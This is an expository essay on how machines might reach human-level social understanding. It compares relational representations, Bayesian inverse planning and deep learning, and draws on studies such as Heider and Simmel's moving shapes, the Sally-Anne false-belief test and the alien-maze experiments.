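# Relational reasoning, probabilistic models of other minds and deep learning as a route to human-level social understanding

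## Social understanding and three ways to build it into machines

Social competence is the ability to recognise social situations, infer what other people think and want and how they relate to one another, and act well on that basis. Most adults do this all day with little effort. They notice that two strangers are quarrelling, guess that a colleague has not yet heard some bad news, and choose their words to suit. Cognitive scientists study how people manage it, and AI researchers try to build machines that can. Researchers in both fields disagree about what it takes. Some hold that a machine needs special parts, such as an explicit record of the relationships between people or a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Others hold that a large enough neural network will learn all of it from data.

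### One scene at a food truck

Suppose Alice and Bob buy one burrito at a food truck and eat it together, taking bites from the same end. Someone in the queue who sees only this will usually conclude that they were hungry, or at least wanted that burrito, and that they had a shared plan and neither needed to ask whether the other minded. The observer will also conclude that they are probably a couple or close friends, and almost certainly not colleagues or people who met an hour ago. The observer might also guess that they had no knife.

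The scene comes from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which reports six experiments with 1,554 participants on stories of this kind. When the story made clear that the pair badly wanted the food, or that a knife was hard to get, participants took the shared bites as weaker evidence of closeness. When the story gave the pair a formal relationship and did not mention a knife, participants suspected that a knife was far away. Sharing a burrito therefore has no fixed social meaning. Hunger, friendship and a missing knife are competing explanations for the same act, so learning about one changes what the act implies about the others.

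Social competence also includes acting sensibly on what one has inferred. A cashier who has understood the scene will ask for one payment, and a colleague of Bob's walking past may wave and keep going.

### The moving shapes of Heider and Simmel

People draw conclusions like these even from moving shapes. In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes that they had made from cardboard cut-outs, and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, one section of which opens and closes like a door. One woman described it in almost purely geometrical terms. The other 33 described living beings, in most cases people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story.

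A second group of 36 students were told to treat the shapes as persons and then answered questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "bully" or "quarrelsome". Half of the group saw two men fighting over a woman, though one student saw an angry mother punishing two children who had come home late. Heider and Simmel attributed the interpretations that nearly everyone shared to simple features of the motion. For example, if one shape moves up to another and stops, and the second immediately starts moving in the same direction, viewers see the first hit the second.

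Movement alone did not always reveal motive in Heider and Simmel's film. When the disc enters the house, it could be hiding or someone could have pushed it in. Most viewers said it was hiding, which Heider and Simmel attributed to the fight going on outside at the same moment. They also showed the film backwards to a third group of 44. All but two still saw people, but their stories varied widely. One was about a prisoner who slips away from his executioner, and another was about a husband and wife at odds over a child.

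The film shows that people see aims, characters and relationships in motion alone, without faces or words, and that they do it by fitting each movement into a larger story. Heider and Simmel wrote that their experiments could not show how people do this. Researchers who now disagree about the answer all treat the film as part of their subject.

Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, collected ratings from 308 people on a set of 500 computer animations in which a simulator had given each pair of shapes friendly, neutral or adversarial goals. In 200 of the 296 videos with neutral goals, the most common rating was "friendly" or "adversarial". People see social meaning even where the maker of the animation put none, so a machine that recovered the simulator's settings perfectly would often disagree with human viewers.

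### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The onlooker at the truck is partly using theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. Leslie (1994) credits the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who introduced it in 1978. An observer can't see beliefs and has to infer them from what a person does, says or has had the chance to see. Beliefs can also be about other people's beliefs. Alice may have a belief about the burrito (first order), and Bob may have a belief about what Alice believes (second order).

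Social competence is broader than reasoning about beliefs. Seeing that two people are close, or that a conversation has turned hostile, may or may not require thinking about beliefs, and much of the later argument depends on whether it does.

Psychologists also disagree about how theory of mind works in people. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) distinguishes three main accounts. In theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work and apply it to each case. In simulation theory, they ask what they would do in the other person's place. Modular accounts propose a specialised brain mechanism, perhaps a product of evolution.

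The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne story. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted it from a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who just reports where the marble is will say "in the box". To say "in the basket", the child has to set aside that knowledge and answer from Sally's false belief. If her belief were true, reporting where the marble is would also give the right answer. Leslie reports that children understand the story by about the age of four.

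A child may also answer wrongly because of trouble following the plot or keeping two locations in mind. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990. In her version, Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. This story is about as hard to follow, but the question is not about a belief. A child who answers correctly about the photograph but wrongly about Sally has trouble with beliefs in particular.

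Right answers are harder to interpret when they come from a machine. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare the case with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot would pass, but the result would not tell us anything about self-recognition. Hu and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a system that takes a theory-of-mind test gives the answers people give, and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They think much of the disagreement over language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) comes from researchers answering different questions.

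### Three ingredients

**Relational representation** describes a situation as a set of things and the relations between them. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an entity as an element with attributes, a relation as a property between entities, and a rule as a function that turns entities and relations into further ones. At the truck, the entities are Alice, Bob, the burrito and the knife, and the relations include "eats from", "stands next to" and "is a friend of". This representation is attractive because its rules can be reused. A rule about two people who eat from one dish applies to any two people and any dish, including combinations the system has not encountered. A relational inductive bias is a built-in preference for solutions of this form. A graph network has one because it stores entities as nodes and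 relations as edges, and updates both by passing messages between them. Relations can also include allegiances. *Theory of Minds* (2019) builds nested team structures, in which one player's plan may be the best reply to two others who are cooperating.

**Probabilistic inference** uses Bayes' rule to work back from evidence to its uncertain causes. The prior is how plausible an explanation was before the evidence came in, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Multiplying the two for each explanation, then scaling the results to add up to one, gives the posterior, or revised plausibility. Suppose that 50 of every 200 pairs at the truck are close, that close pairs bite from the same burrito half the time, and that other pairs do so one time in fifty. Then 25 close pairs and 3 other pairs share bites, so an onlooker who sees shared bites should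 be about 90% sure that the pair is close. If there is no knife and other pairs share one time in ten, 15 of them share bites along with the same 25 close pairs, and the onlooker's confidence should fall to about 63%. Inverse planning applies this reasoning to minds by assuming that people mostly choose sensible actions and inferring which goals and beliefs would have made the observed action sensible.

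**Deep learning** gradually adjusts the connections in a many-layered neural network until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Battaglia and colleagues describe the usual design philosophy as "end-to-end", meaning that the designer assumes as little as possible in advance and relies on the data, which makes sense when data and computing power are cheap. A language model, for example, may have been trained on many stories in which couples share food and colleagues ask for a second fork. It can continue a new story of that sort although nobody has defined friendship for it or built a component to represent it. This approach needs a lot of data, and critics doubt that what such a network has learned will carry over to situations unlike its examples.

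These approaches are easy to combine. A graph network is itself a deep neural network, and a probabilistic model can include neural networks. Every network also rests on some assumptions. Battaglia and colleagues point out that the convolutional layers in image-recognition networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, whereas fully connected layers build in very few assumptions. Researchers disagree about how much structure the designer should supply and what kind.

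### Four positions

Some researchers think inference about minds is the core of social understanding. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) contrast this view with "cue-based" accounts, in which people use learned associations to link a movement directly to a mental state (he reaches for it, so he wants it). They argue that people need a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions even to understand someone walking towards an object.

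Malik and Isik, by contrast, hold that relational networks suffice for much of everyday social perception. Their SocialGNN, a graph network, classifies the animated shapes as friendly, neutral or adversarial from positions, movements and contacts, without representing anyone's mind. They accept that people also reason about mental states, especially when the visual cues are unclear.

A third view is that general-purpose learning is enough. Supporters point out that language models began to pass the classic tests without being trained for them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the debate to Michal Kosinski's 2023 report of this result. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) supports the view on a smaller scale, reporting that neural networks that had learned only first-order beliefs showed some ability to answer questions about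 beliefs about beliefs.

The combination view holds that a machine needs all three ingredients, though some of the work behind it argues for only two. Battaglia and colleagues argue against choosing between hand-built structure and learning, but their case is about relations and has little to do with minds. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) uses neural networks to turn words and pictures into a symbolic description, then runs Bayesian inference on it. The burrito model of Chen and colleagues contains all three: a variable for the relationship, inference by Bayes' rule, and a language model that proposes what else the pair could have done. But Chen and colleagues present it as an account of how people judge, and do not claim that a machine needs all three.

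The three positions are partly compatible. The first two are mainly about people, and both could be partly right. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, a brain-imaging study, reports a distinct contribution from each kind of processing. The third position is mainly about machines. If it is true, a machine may reach human-level understanding by a method that no human brain uses.

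### What "human-level" could mean

In the simplest sense, a system is human-level if it does as well as the average person on a test. That means getting as many questions right as people do or, when a question has no right answer, giving the answer people typically give. Test designers often supply an answer key without checking it against people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 participants a sample of items from nine AI benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgement, and found that participants agreed with the key only 69.7% of the time on average. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a machine with a perfect score would disagree with people more often than not.

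In a stricter sense, human-level understanding means matching people's pattern of errors and uncertainty. Ying and colleagues call this "human-like" and keep "human-level" for accuracy. If people split sixty to forty over whether a joke is cruel, a human-like system should reflect that split, and it should be unsure where people are unsure. A system may score higher than people by a method quite unlike theirs, or score lower while making the same kinds of mistakes as people.

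In the third sense, the system acts as well as a person would when dealing with a partner. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. Their example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays the same move for a hundred rounds. Several language models of the time predicted that move more than nine times in ten but still played rock, paper and scissors about equally often, whereas almost any person who had spotted the pattern would have started to win.

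Supporters of the different positions tend to use different senses of social understanding. The case for general-purpose learning has relied on test scores, such as the finding, which Hu and colleagues cite, that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Baker and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, instead test whether a model reproduces the graded strength of people's judgements, which is closer to the second sense. Malik and Isik check both the most common human answer and the spread of answers on each video. Critics of language models have made the most use of the third sense. The film, the Sally-Anne story and the burrito stories do not test it, because the person answering only watches what happens.

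## The argument that all three are needed

The case for the combination view can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. People infer a great deal about others from little evidence, even in situations they have never met before.
2. They can do this only because they have structured models of people and situations, with parts they can recombine.
3. The evidence is usually ambiguous, so the inference has to come in degrees.
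4. Nobody can write all these models by hand, so a machine must learn or retrieve them at scale, along with the perception that feeds them.

The conclusion is that a machine needs all three ingredients to understand people as well as people do.

No single source sets out the whole argument. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026), an essay by a cognitive scientist at MIT, comes closest and supports every premise to some extent. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) mainly defends the claims about little evidence, structured models and learning. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defends the same three claims, and Battaglia and colleagues defend the claims about structure and learning.

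These researchers also differ in how much they claim. Battaglia and colleagues call relational biases "an essential ingredient for human-like intelligence". Tenenbaum calls it only "a reasonable bet" that combining Bayesian inference and language models will take researchers far.

### A lot from a little

Lake and colleagues call everyday theory of mind "intuitive psychology". They count it among the abilities a learner needs early, because it speeds up all later learning. At around three months, infants begin to distinguish neutral agents from those who hinder others.

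Lake and colleagues' main example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. Someone who watches an experienced player for a few minutes sees the player steer away from the birds, infers that the player thinks birds are dangerous, and avoids them too, without first losing a life to one. They contrast this with a learning system that had first practised 13 other Atari games for about 18.5 hours each. It still needed one or two million frames of a new game to reach scores that Lake and colleagues had informally observed people reaching in minutes.

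Here, "little evidence" can mean that the observer sees only one short scene, or that the observer has had little experience in total. The onlooker at the food truck sees a few seconds of eating but has spent decades around other people. A language model can also judge a two-line story, after training on far more text than anyone could read. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) puts a person's language input at 10 to 100 million words and a large model's at trillions of words or parts of words.

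To understand people, a machine has to make sense of short scenes, but it is not obvious that it has to learn from little training data. If it doesn't, the argument is much weaker. Lake and colleagues accept that human players bring years of experience to a new game, but they reply that experience transfers well only if the learner stores it in the right form, which is the subject of the next premise.

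### Parts that can be recombined

Suppose one agent, A, is heading for a box and another, B, moves into its path. Adults and infants are likely to see B as hindering A. The simple rule of thinking worse of anyone who blocks someone else's path would cover this case but not others. If A is a known villain, blocking A looks good. If the box holds something harmful and A does not know it, B is protecting A. If A knows and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic.

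Lake and colleagues use this example against cue-based accounts of social understanding, because the rule needs a new exception for each variation. In a model where agents have goals and beliefs, each variation changes only one or two values, such as what A believes about the box. Inverse planning uses this kind of model.

The example shows that a handwritten list of cues soon becomes unmanageable. It is a weaker objection to a trained network, which can learn the exceptions from examples. Lake and colleagues allowed that a network with a tremendous amount of varied training might approximate an infant's reasoning without learning anything about goals. They doubted that it would cope when the setting or the goals changed, but they had no results to support this, since in 2016 deep networks had not yet been tried on such scenes.

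Battaglia and colleagues give the general form of the argument. They call the reuse of familiar parts in new combinations "combinatorial generalisation", and they cite graph networks as evidence that relational structure helps with it. These networks learned to predict the motion of simulated physical objects, then made accurate predictions for systems with half or twice as many objects, with no further training. By analogy, a system that has learned how people behave in groups of three might also handle a group of seven, but the evidence is about objects such as balls and springs, which have no beliefs about one another.

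### The relational bottleneck

Webb and colleagues describe how a neural network can acquire such structure without anyone specifying the relations in advance. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to the later stages of reasoning. Take three pictures in a row: a dog, a cat and the same dog. The bottleneck compares them in pairs and passes on "different" for the first and second, "same" for the first and third, and "different" for the second and third. A plane, a car and the same plane produce the same three values, so whatever the later stages learn about the pattern from dogs and cats applies immediately to planes and cars.

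The input is a set of objects X = (x₁, …, x_N), and the bottleneck passes on only R = {r(xᵢ, xⱼ)} for every pair with i ≠ j. The relation r is usually an inner product, φ(xᵢ)·ψ(xⱼ), where φ and ψ are learned encodings that turn each object into a list of numbers. The product measures how well the two lists match. Using two different encodings lets r represent one-way relations, such as "is greater than".

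The justification comes from information theory. A good internal summary Z of the input X keeps what helps to predict the answer Y and drops the rest. Formally, it minimises I(X; Z) − λ·I(Z; Y), where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and λ sets the weight of prediction relative to compression. If relations alone are enough to predict the answer, restricting Z to them loses nothing needed for the prediction and leaves the network far fewer possible summaries to search, so it can learn from fewer examples.

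The results fit this reasoning. One network with a relational bottleneck learned patterns like the one above from as few as four examples. Children typically need fewer than about 20 for relational tasks, and standard networks need thousands. The relational network was also the only one in the comparison that could handle new objects when 95 of 100 were held back during training.

These tasks involve simple relations, mostly "same" and "different", and Webb and colleagues leave open whether the approach can cover the full range of relations that people think about. Social judgements also depend on attributes of individuals, which a strict bottleneck would discard. For example, whether sharing bites of food suggests romance depends partly on how hungry the two people are. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that human reasoning mixes abstract and concrete information, and suggest a looser bottleneck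 that lets some concrete detail through.

### Judgements in degrees

Tenenbaum holds that minds evolved to make good bets. An agent with a model of its surroundings can estimate how rewarding each possible future would be, along with each action's drawbacks and chance of success, then choose the action with the best expected balance. A person's model of the world includes other people, who have models of their own, so understanding them requires inverse planning.

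Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, gives the example of a household camera that detects someone at the gate with a box at 22:04. The person could be a courier or a burglar. Better image recognition cannot settle this, because a goal is not visible. Bayes' rule breaks the question into ones that can be answered: how common burglary is in the area at that hour, whether couriers deliver so late, and whether the household is expecting a parcel. If someone in the house cancels the order, one of these numbers changes and the verdict shifts accordingly. The owner can also check which number caused the shift.

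Soru also makes the strongest claim of necessity among these writers. He conjectures that language models cannot reach superhuman intelligence until they hold knowledge as distinct propositions with consistent probabilities. He says a language model would refute this if its probabilities stayed consistent when someone paraphrased or translated the question, and if it also added up evidence correctly across all the cases a general statement covers.

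Even if judgements must come in degrees, that does not mean a machine must apply Bayes' rule explicitly, because ordinary neural networks also produce graded answers. Lake and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall, and its confidence rose and fell with people's from tower to tower. A probabilistic simulation of falling blocks matched people more closely and used data more efficiently, since the network needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer this one question about towers of two to four cubes. But the network still learned much the same kind of judgement without a probabilistic model.

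### Learning the models

Structured probabilistic models are slow to run and take a lot of work to write. Considering every possible explanation of a scene usually takes too much computation, yet people grasp a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggest training a neural network on the results of slow inference, so that it learns to make a good guess directly.

A team at the AI company DeepMind, including Peter Battaglia, worried about the work of writing models by hand. Their reply to Lake and his co-authors, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), accepted the list of ingredients but argued that machines should learn their own models. The team granted that people can design models of physics and of other minds, because mature sciences describe both, but doubted that anyone could do the same for human dialogue,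 Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They also observed that scientists draw on a lifetime of experience when they design a model, so the model has indirectly had a kind of training too.

Tenenbaum concedes that in every domain where his field has a model that predicts human reasoning well, scientists wrote at least part of the code. To address this, his group has built a prototype in which a language model drafts a small probabilistic model for each new situation. Perception is another difficulty. In 2018, Battaglia and colleagues knew of no single method that could reliably pick out separate entities from raw images or sound.

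Supporters of general-purpose learning can accept this premise as it stands. They dispute that anything else needs adding.

### Growing up and scaling up

Tenenbaum addresses that dispute by contrasting two ways of making an intelligent machine. "Scaling up" begins with a simple mechanism that learns to predict patterns in data, and its supporters hope that models of the world, reasoning, social understanding and morality will emerge as it gets larger. "Growing up" begins with an agent that can already model its surroundings and act sensibly on that model, as Tenenbaum thinks all animals can, and adds language afterwards. A mouse has no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's, but it can find its way through situations it has never encountered.

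He expects scaled-up systems to be "jagged", meaning excellent at some hard tasks and poor at much easier ones. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high-school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, the same company's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on that contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. In a January 2025 study, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text could do basic visual tasks but struggled to match people's judgements about physics, causes and other minds in the same scenes.

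Each of these results describes particular models at a particular date. Tenenbaum's account predicts them, but they would also appear if the models only needed more or better training. To show that scaling must fail, one would need a reason why no amount of training could close the gap. Tenenbaum does not offer one, and he says that he does not mean his remarks as a criticism of scaling, which he calls "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars". He claims that growing up is the better route to understanding the mind and to building machines that think as people do, and probably a much cheaper one.

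### Networks that acquire structure by themselves

The strongest objection to the claim that all three are needed is that large networks appear to develop relational structure without anyone designing it in. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found three stages in how the language model Llama3-70B works out abstract rules. Early parts of the network convert words into abstract variables according to how the words relate to one another, middle parts find the pattern among the variables, and late parts turn the predicted variable back into a word.

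McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in seven language models. They tested whether a model stores a sentence as a set of pairs, each joining a word to its role, such as "cats" with "subject". When they replaced the model's internal representation with one computed from such pairs, the output hardly changed. They could also edit the pairs to make a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. Keeping track of who has which trait and who did what to whom is a basic part of understanding any social situation.

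Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such structure comes from. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences that follow a rule such as ABA or ABB, then altered the part of the network's internal state that represented the rule. If the network used the rule, its answer should switch to the one the other rule requires. The "flip rate" is the share of cases in which the answer switched this way.

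A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached a flip rate of 100%. A plain network of fully connected layers, which has very little relational bias, also reached 100%, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. The variety of the training data was decisive. The flip rate was near zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. It also fell from 98% to near zero when each symbol always played the same role in training. With few symbols to learn from, networks trained this way gave wrong answers when the researchers swapped the roles.

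Taylor Webb led the relational bottleneck review and supervised this later work, and Li and Webb say their result qualifies the earlier proposal. Inner products may speed up learning, but a network with enough varied data can learn without them. Li and Webb found the same in a second task, in which a network reads something like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall".

These findings support the premise that understanding requires structure. McCoy and colleagues draw the same conclusion, because even networks that start without symbolic structure end up using it. But the findings weaken the further claim that the designer must supply that structure. Lake and colleagues never made that claim, and were explicitly neutral on whether a machine should learn its ingredients or start with them. A combination view that is neutral in this way is hard to tell apart from general-purpose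 learning, because a large trained network could fit both.

The remaining disagreement is about how much data it takes and how reliable the result is. A network whose training stories about shared burritos are all about couples could, like the networks that saw each symbol in only one role, learn that shared bites mean romance. It would then misjudge two colleagues who have no knife. Whether this happens in practice depends on how varied the stories are. These three studies also don't test social reasoning. They cover rules, lists, arithmetic, logic, code and sentences, so they don't show whether a network also learns to weigh hunger, friendship and a missing knife against one another. The only evidence on that is indirect. Griffiths and colleagues report that practice on many related tasks can give a network the equivalent of Bayesian priors.

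### Minds and machines

The argument also mixes a claim about how people understand one another with a claim about how best to build a machine that understands people. Griffiths and colleagues help to separate the two with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, while the algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations the system actually uses. Bayes' rule can describe the ideal way to infer a stranger's goal even if nobody's brain applies it. When a Bayesian model predicts people's judgements closely, that is good evidence about the problem they are solving but much weaker evidence about how they solve it.

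Psychologists once took certain abilities, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and learning quickly, as signs of symbols in the mind. Griffiths and colleagues argue that these abilities no longer count as proof, because neural networks now show them too. They still see a role for symbols at the computational level, partly because these networks learn from data that symbolic systems such as language and computer code produce. The five researchers include Brenden Lake, who led the 2016 paper, and Taylor Webb.

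Language models do not settle the claim about minds either. Webb and colleagues point out that these models reach abstract reasoning through far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime, so their success does not explain how a child learns to reason from so little. The premise about little evidence is therefore strongest as part of a theory of human learning.

This argument has less force for engineers, who can train systems on large amounts of text. Lake and colleagues limit their case to AI that takes human thinking as its model, and they quote a textbook's remark that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds. Learning from few examples may still matter when the relevant ones are scarce, as they are for the customs of one family or the history between two colleagues. It may also matter if the aim is a machine that shares people's uncertainty and mistakes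 as well as their accuracy, because there is no particular reason to expect a system that reaches its answers differently to make the same mistakes.

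## The case for probabilistic inference about other minds

Inverse planning is the most fully developed mathematical account of theory of mind. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares it with vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene from the image, just as an observer recovers a goal from actions. In both cases many answers fit the evidence, so the observer has to rely on assumptions. When inferring goals, the main assumption is that people act sensibly.

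### Predicting actions from a goal

The calculation starts by describing the person's situation as a Markov decision problem, the standard mathematical form for a series of choices. The state is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, such as where the person and the walls are. An action is something the person can do in that state, and the model includes a rule for what each action leads to. A reward is what the person gains from reaching a state, and a cost is the effort or time an action takes.

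Baker and colleagues used grid mazes in which an agent could stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Each move carried a penalty equal to its length, 1 for a straight move and √2 for a diagonal one. Staying still also carried a penalty of 1, which gave the agent a reason to keep going, and all penalties stopped once it reached its goal.

The model then works out the value of each action, written Q. This is what the person can expect to end up with by taking the action and carrying on as well as possible afterwards:

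Q(s, a) = R − c(a) − D(s′)

Here R is the reward for reaching the goal, c(a) is the cost of the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and D(s′) is the cost of the lowest-cost route from there to the goal. A computer can find D by starting at the goal and working outwards. If the result of an action is uncertain, as in golf, where the ball may land some way from the target, the model averages over the possible results.

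People do not always take the best action, so the model turns values into probabilities with the softmax choice rule:

P(a | s, goal) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ possible in the state, so the probabilities add up to one. If β is zero, the person acts at random. As β grows, the person takes the best action more reliably.

### Working back to the goal

Bayes' rule reverses the prediction. The probability of a goal, after a series of actions, is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of each action under that goal:

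P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

Imagine a walker in a long corridor with a café at the west end and a library at the east end. Each step costs 1, and an observer starts out thinking that the two goals are equally likely. Suppose the library is 10 steps away. For someone going there, a step east leads to a total cost of 10, which is the step itself and the 9 that remain. A step west leads to a total of 12, because the walker then has 11 steps to go. The reward for arriving is the same either way, so the two actions differ in value by 2. With β = 1, the probability that someone bound for the library steps east is

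1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

and the probability that they step west is 0.12. For someone bound for the café, the two numbers swap.

Now the walker takes one step east. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the library and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for the café. Scaling these to sum to one makes the library 88% likely. After a second step east, the products are about 0.388 and 0.007, and the library is 98% likely.

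The answer depends on the prior and on β. If only one in five people in this corridor go to the library, the first step east raises the probability that the walker is going there from 20% to about 65%. If the observer thinks the walker is rather erratic and sets β to 0.5, then with equal priors the probability is 73% after one step east and 88% after two.

The model also assumes that the walker's goal never changes. If the walker takes two steps east and then two steps west, the evidence cancels and the model treats the two goals as equally likely again. A human observer would probably conclude that the walker had changed their mind and was now going to the café. The model can reach the same conclusion if it includes a one-in-eight chance that the walker switches goals after each step. The café is then about 90% likely after the same four steps, because recent steps count for more than old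 ones.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They told 16 participants to expect videos of intelligent aliens moving towards goals. Each alien was a dot on a grid with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stuck up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 videos stopped partway through the journey, and participants judged how likely the alien was to be heading for each goal.

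In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more journeys to a single marked goal and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

The study compared four models. The simplest assumes the alien has one fixed goal. The second allows the goal to change, as in the corridor. The third allows one subgoal along the way, such as collecting groceries on the way home. The fourth, a cue-based alternative, assumes the alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards and ignores the rest of the path. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect match.

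| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The cue-based model does almost as well as the best planning model in the first experiment. The two make similar predictions for most of the videos, because an alien that walks straight towards something is probably going there under either model. They differ on a small set of videos in which the alien walks round a wall that has a gap in it. Just past the wall, its latest step is equally consistent with goals A and B, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. The cue-based model rated A and B about equally likely. So there is clear evidence that people consider routes the alien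 could have taken but didn't, though it comes from a few cases.

In the third experiment, people who saw an alien make a long detour inferred that it had a stop to make along the way, and they became surer when it passed through the same spot from several starting places. The fixed-goal model failed because it always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model failed because it treated each detour as a change of mind and predicted more of them.

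### Can a flexible model explain anything?

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a model with enough hidden goals could account for any behaviour, since every small deviation in someone's path could be treated as a separate goal. They reply that Bayes' rule limits this problem. A complicated goal has a lower prior than a simple one, so it is preferred only if it makes the observed path much more probable. One small deviation is therefore more likely to be noise, but a large detour repeated on several journeys is unlikely to be. To guard against overfitting when comparing models, they repeatedly fitted each model to part of the data and scored it on the rest.

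A harder version of the objection is that the changing-goal model fitted people's judgements best in the first two experiments but the subgoal model did in the third, so one could suspect that some version will always fit. In response, Baker and colleagues calculated how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using people's judgements. In every experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched people's judgements. People may therefore choose which kind of goal to attribute based on what they see, as a good statistician would.

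This is a good answer to the worry about the choice of model, but the values of β are still fitted. The best value was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest reasons for the low value in the second experiment, including that participants were told scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

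The findings also do not settle which psychological account of theory of mind is correct. An observer could reach the same judgements by applying a theory of how agents plan or, as simulation theory proposes, by running their own planning in reverse. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how observers themselves plan in a maze and checking whether that predicts how they interpret others.

### Adding beliefs

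The aliens could see the whole maze, so what they believed was always true. That makes the calculation simpler but rules out cases like Sally and her marble. To handle those cases, the model needs an agent that sees only part of the scene and may be wrong about the rest. A partially observable Markov decision process describes such an agent mathematically. The agent has a belief instead of a known state, and the belief is a list of probabilities, one for each way the world might be.

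Baker and colleagues, in the 2017 study of belief and desire that contrasted models of minds with cue-based accounts, break the agent's behaviour into perceiving, updating beliefs and planning. For a single action A, the observer's inference is:

P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(B₀, D, S) × P(P | S) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(A | B₁, D)

- P(B₀, D, S) is the prior over the agent's first belief B₀, its desires D and the situation S.
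- P(P | S) is the probability of what the agent sees, P, in that situation. For someone relying on sight, this depends on what is in their line of view.
- P(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how the agent revises its belief to B₁ after seeing P.
- P(A | B₁, D) is the softmax choice rule again, now with values that depend on what the agent believes.

In their example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots, so at least one is always missing. He can see the Korean truck nearby but not the far spot, which is behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

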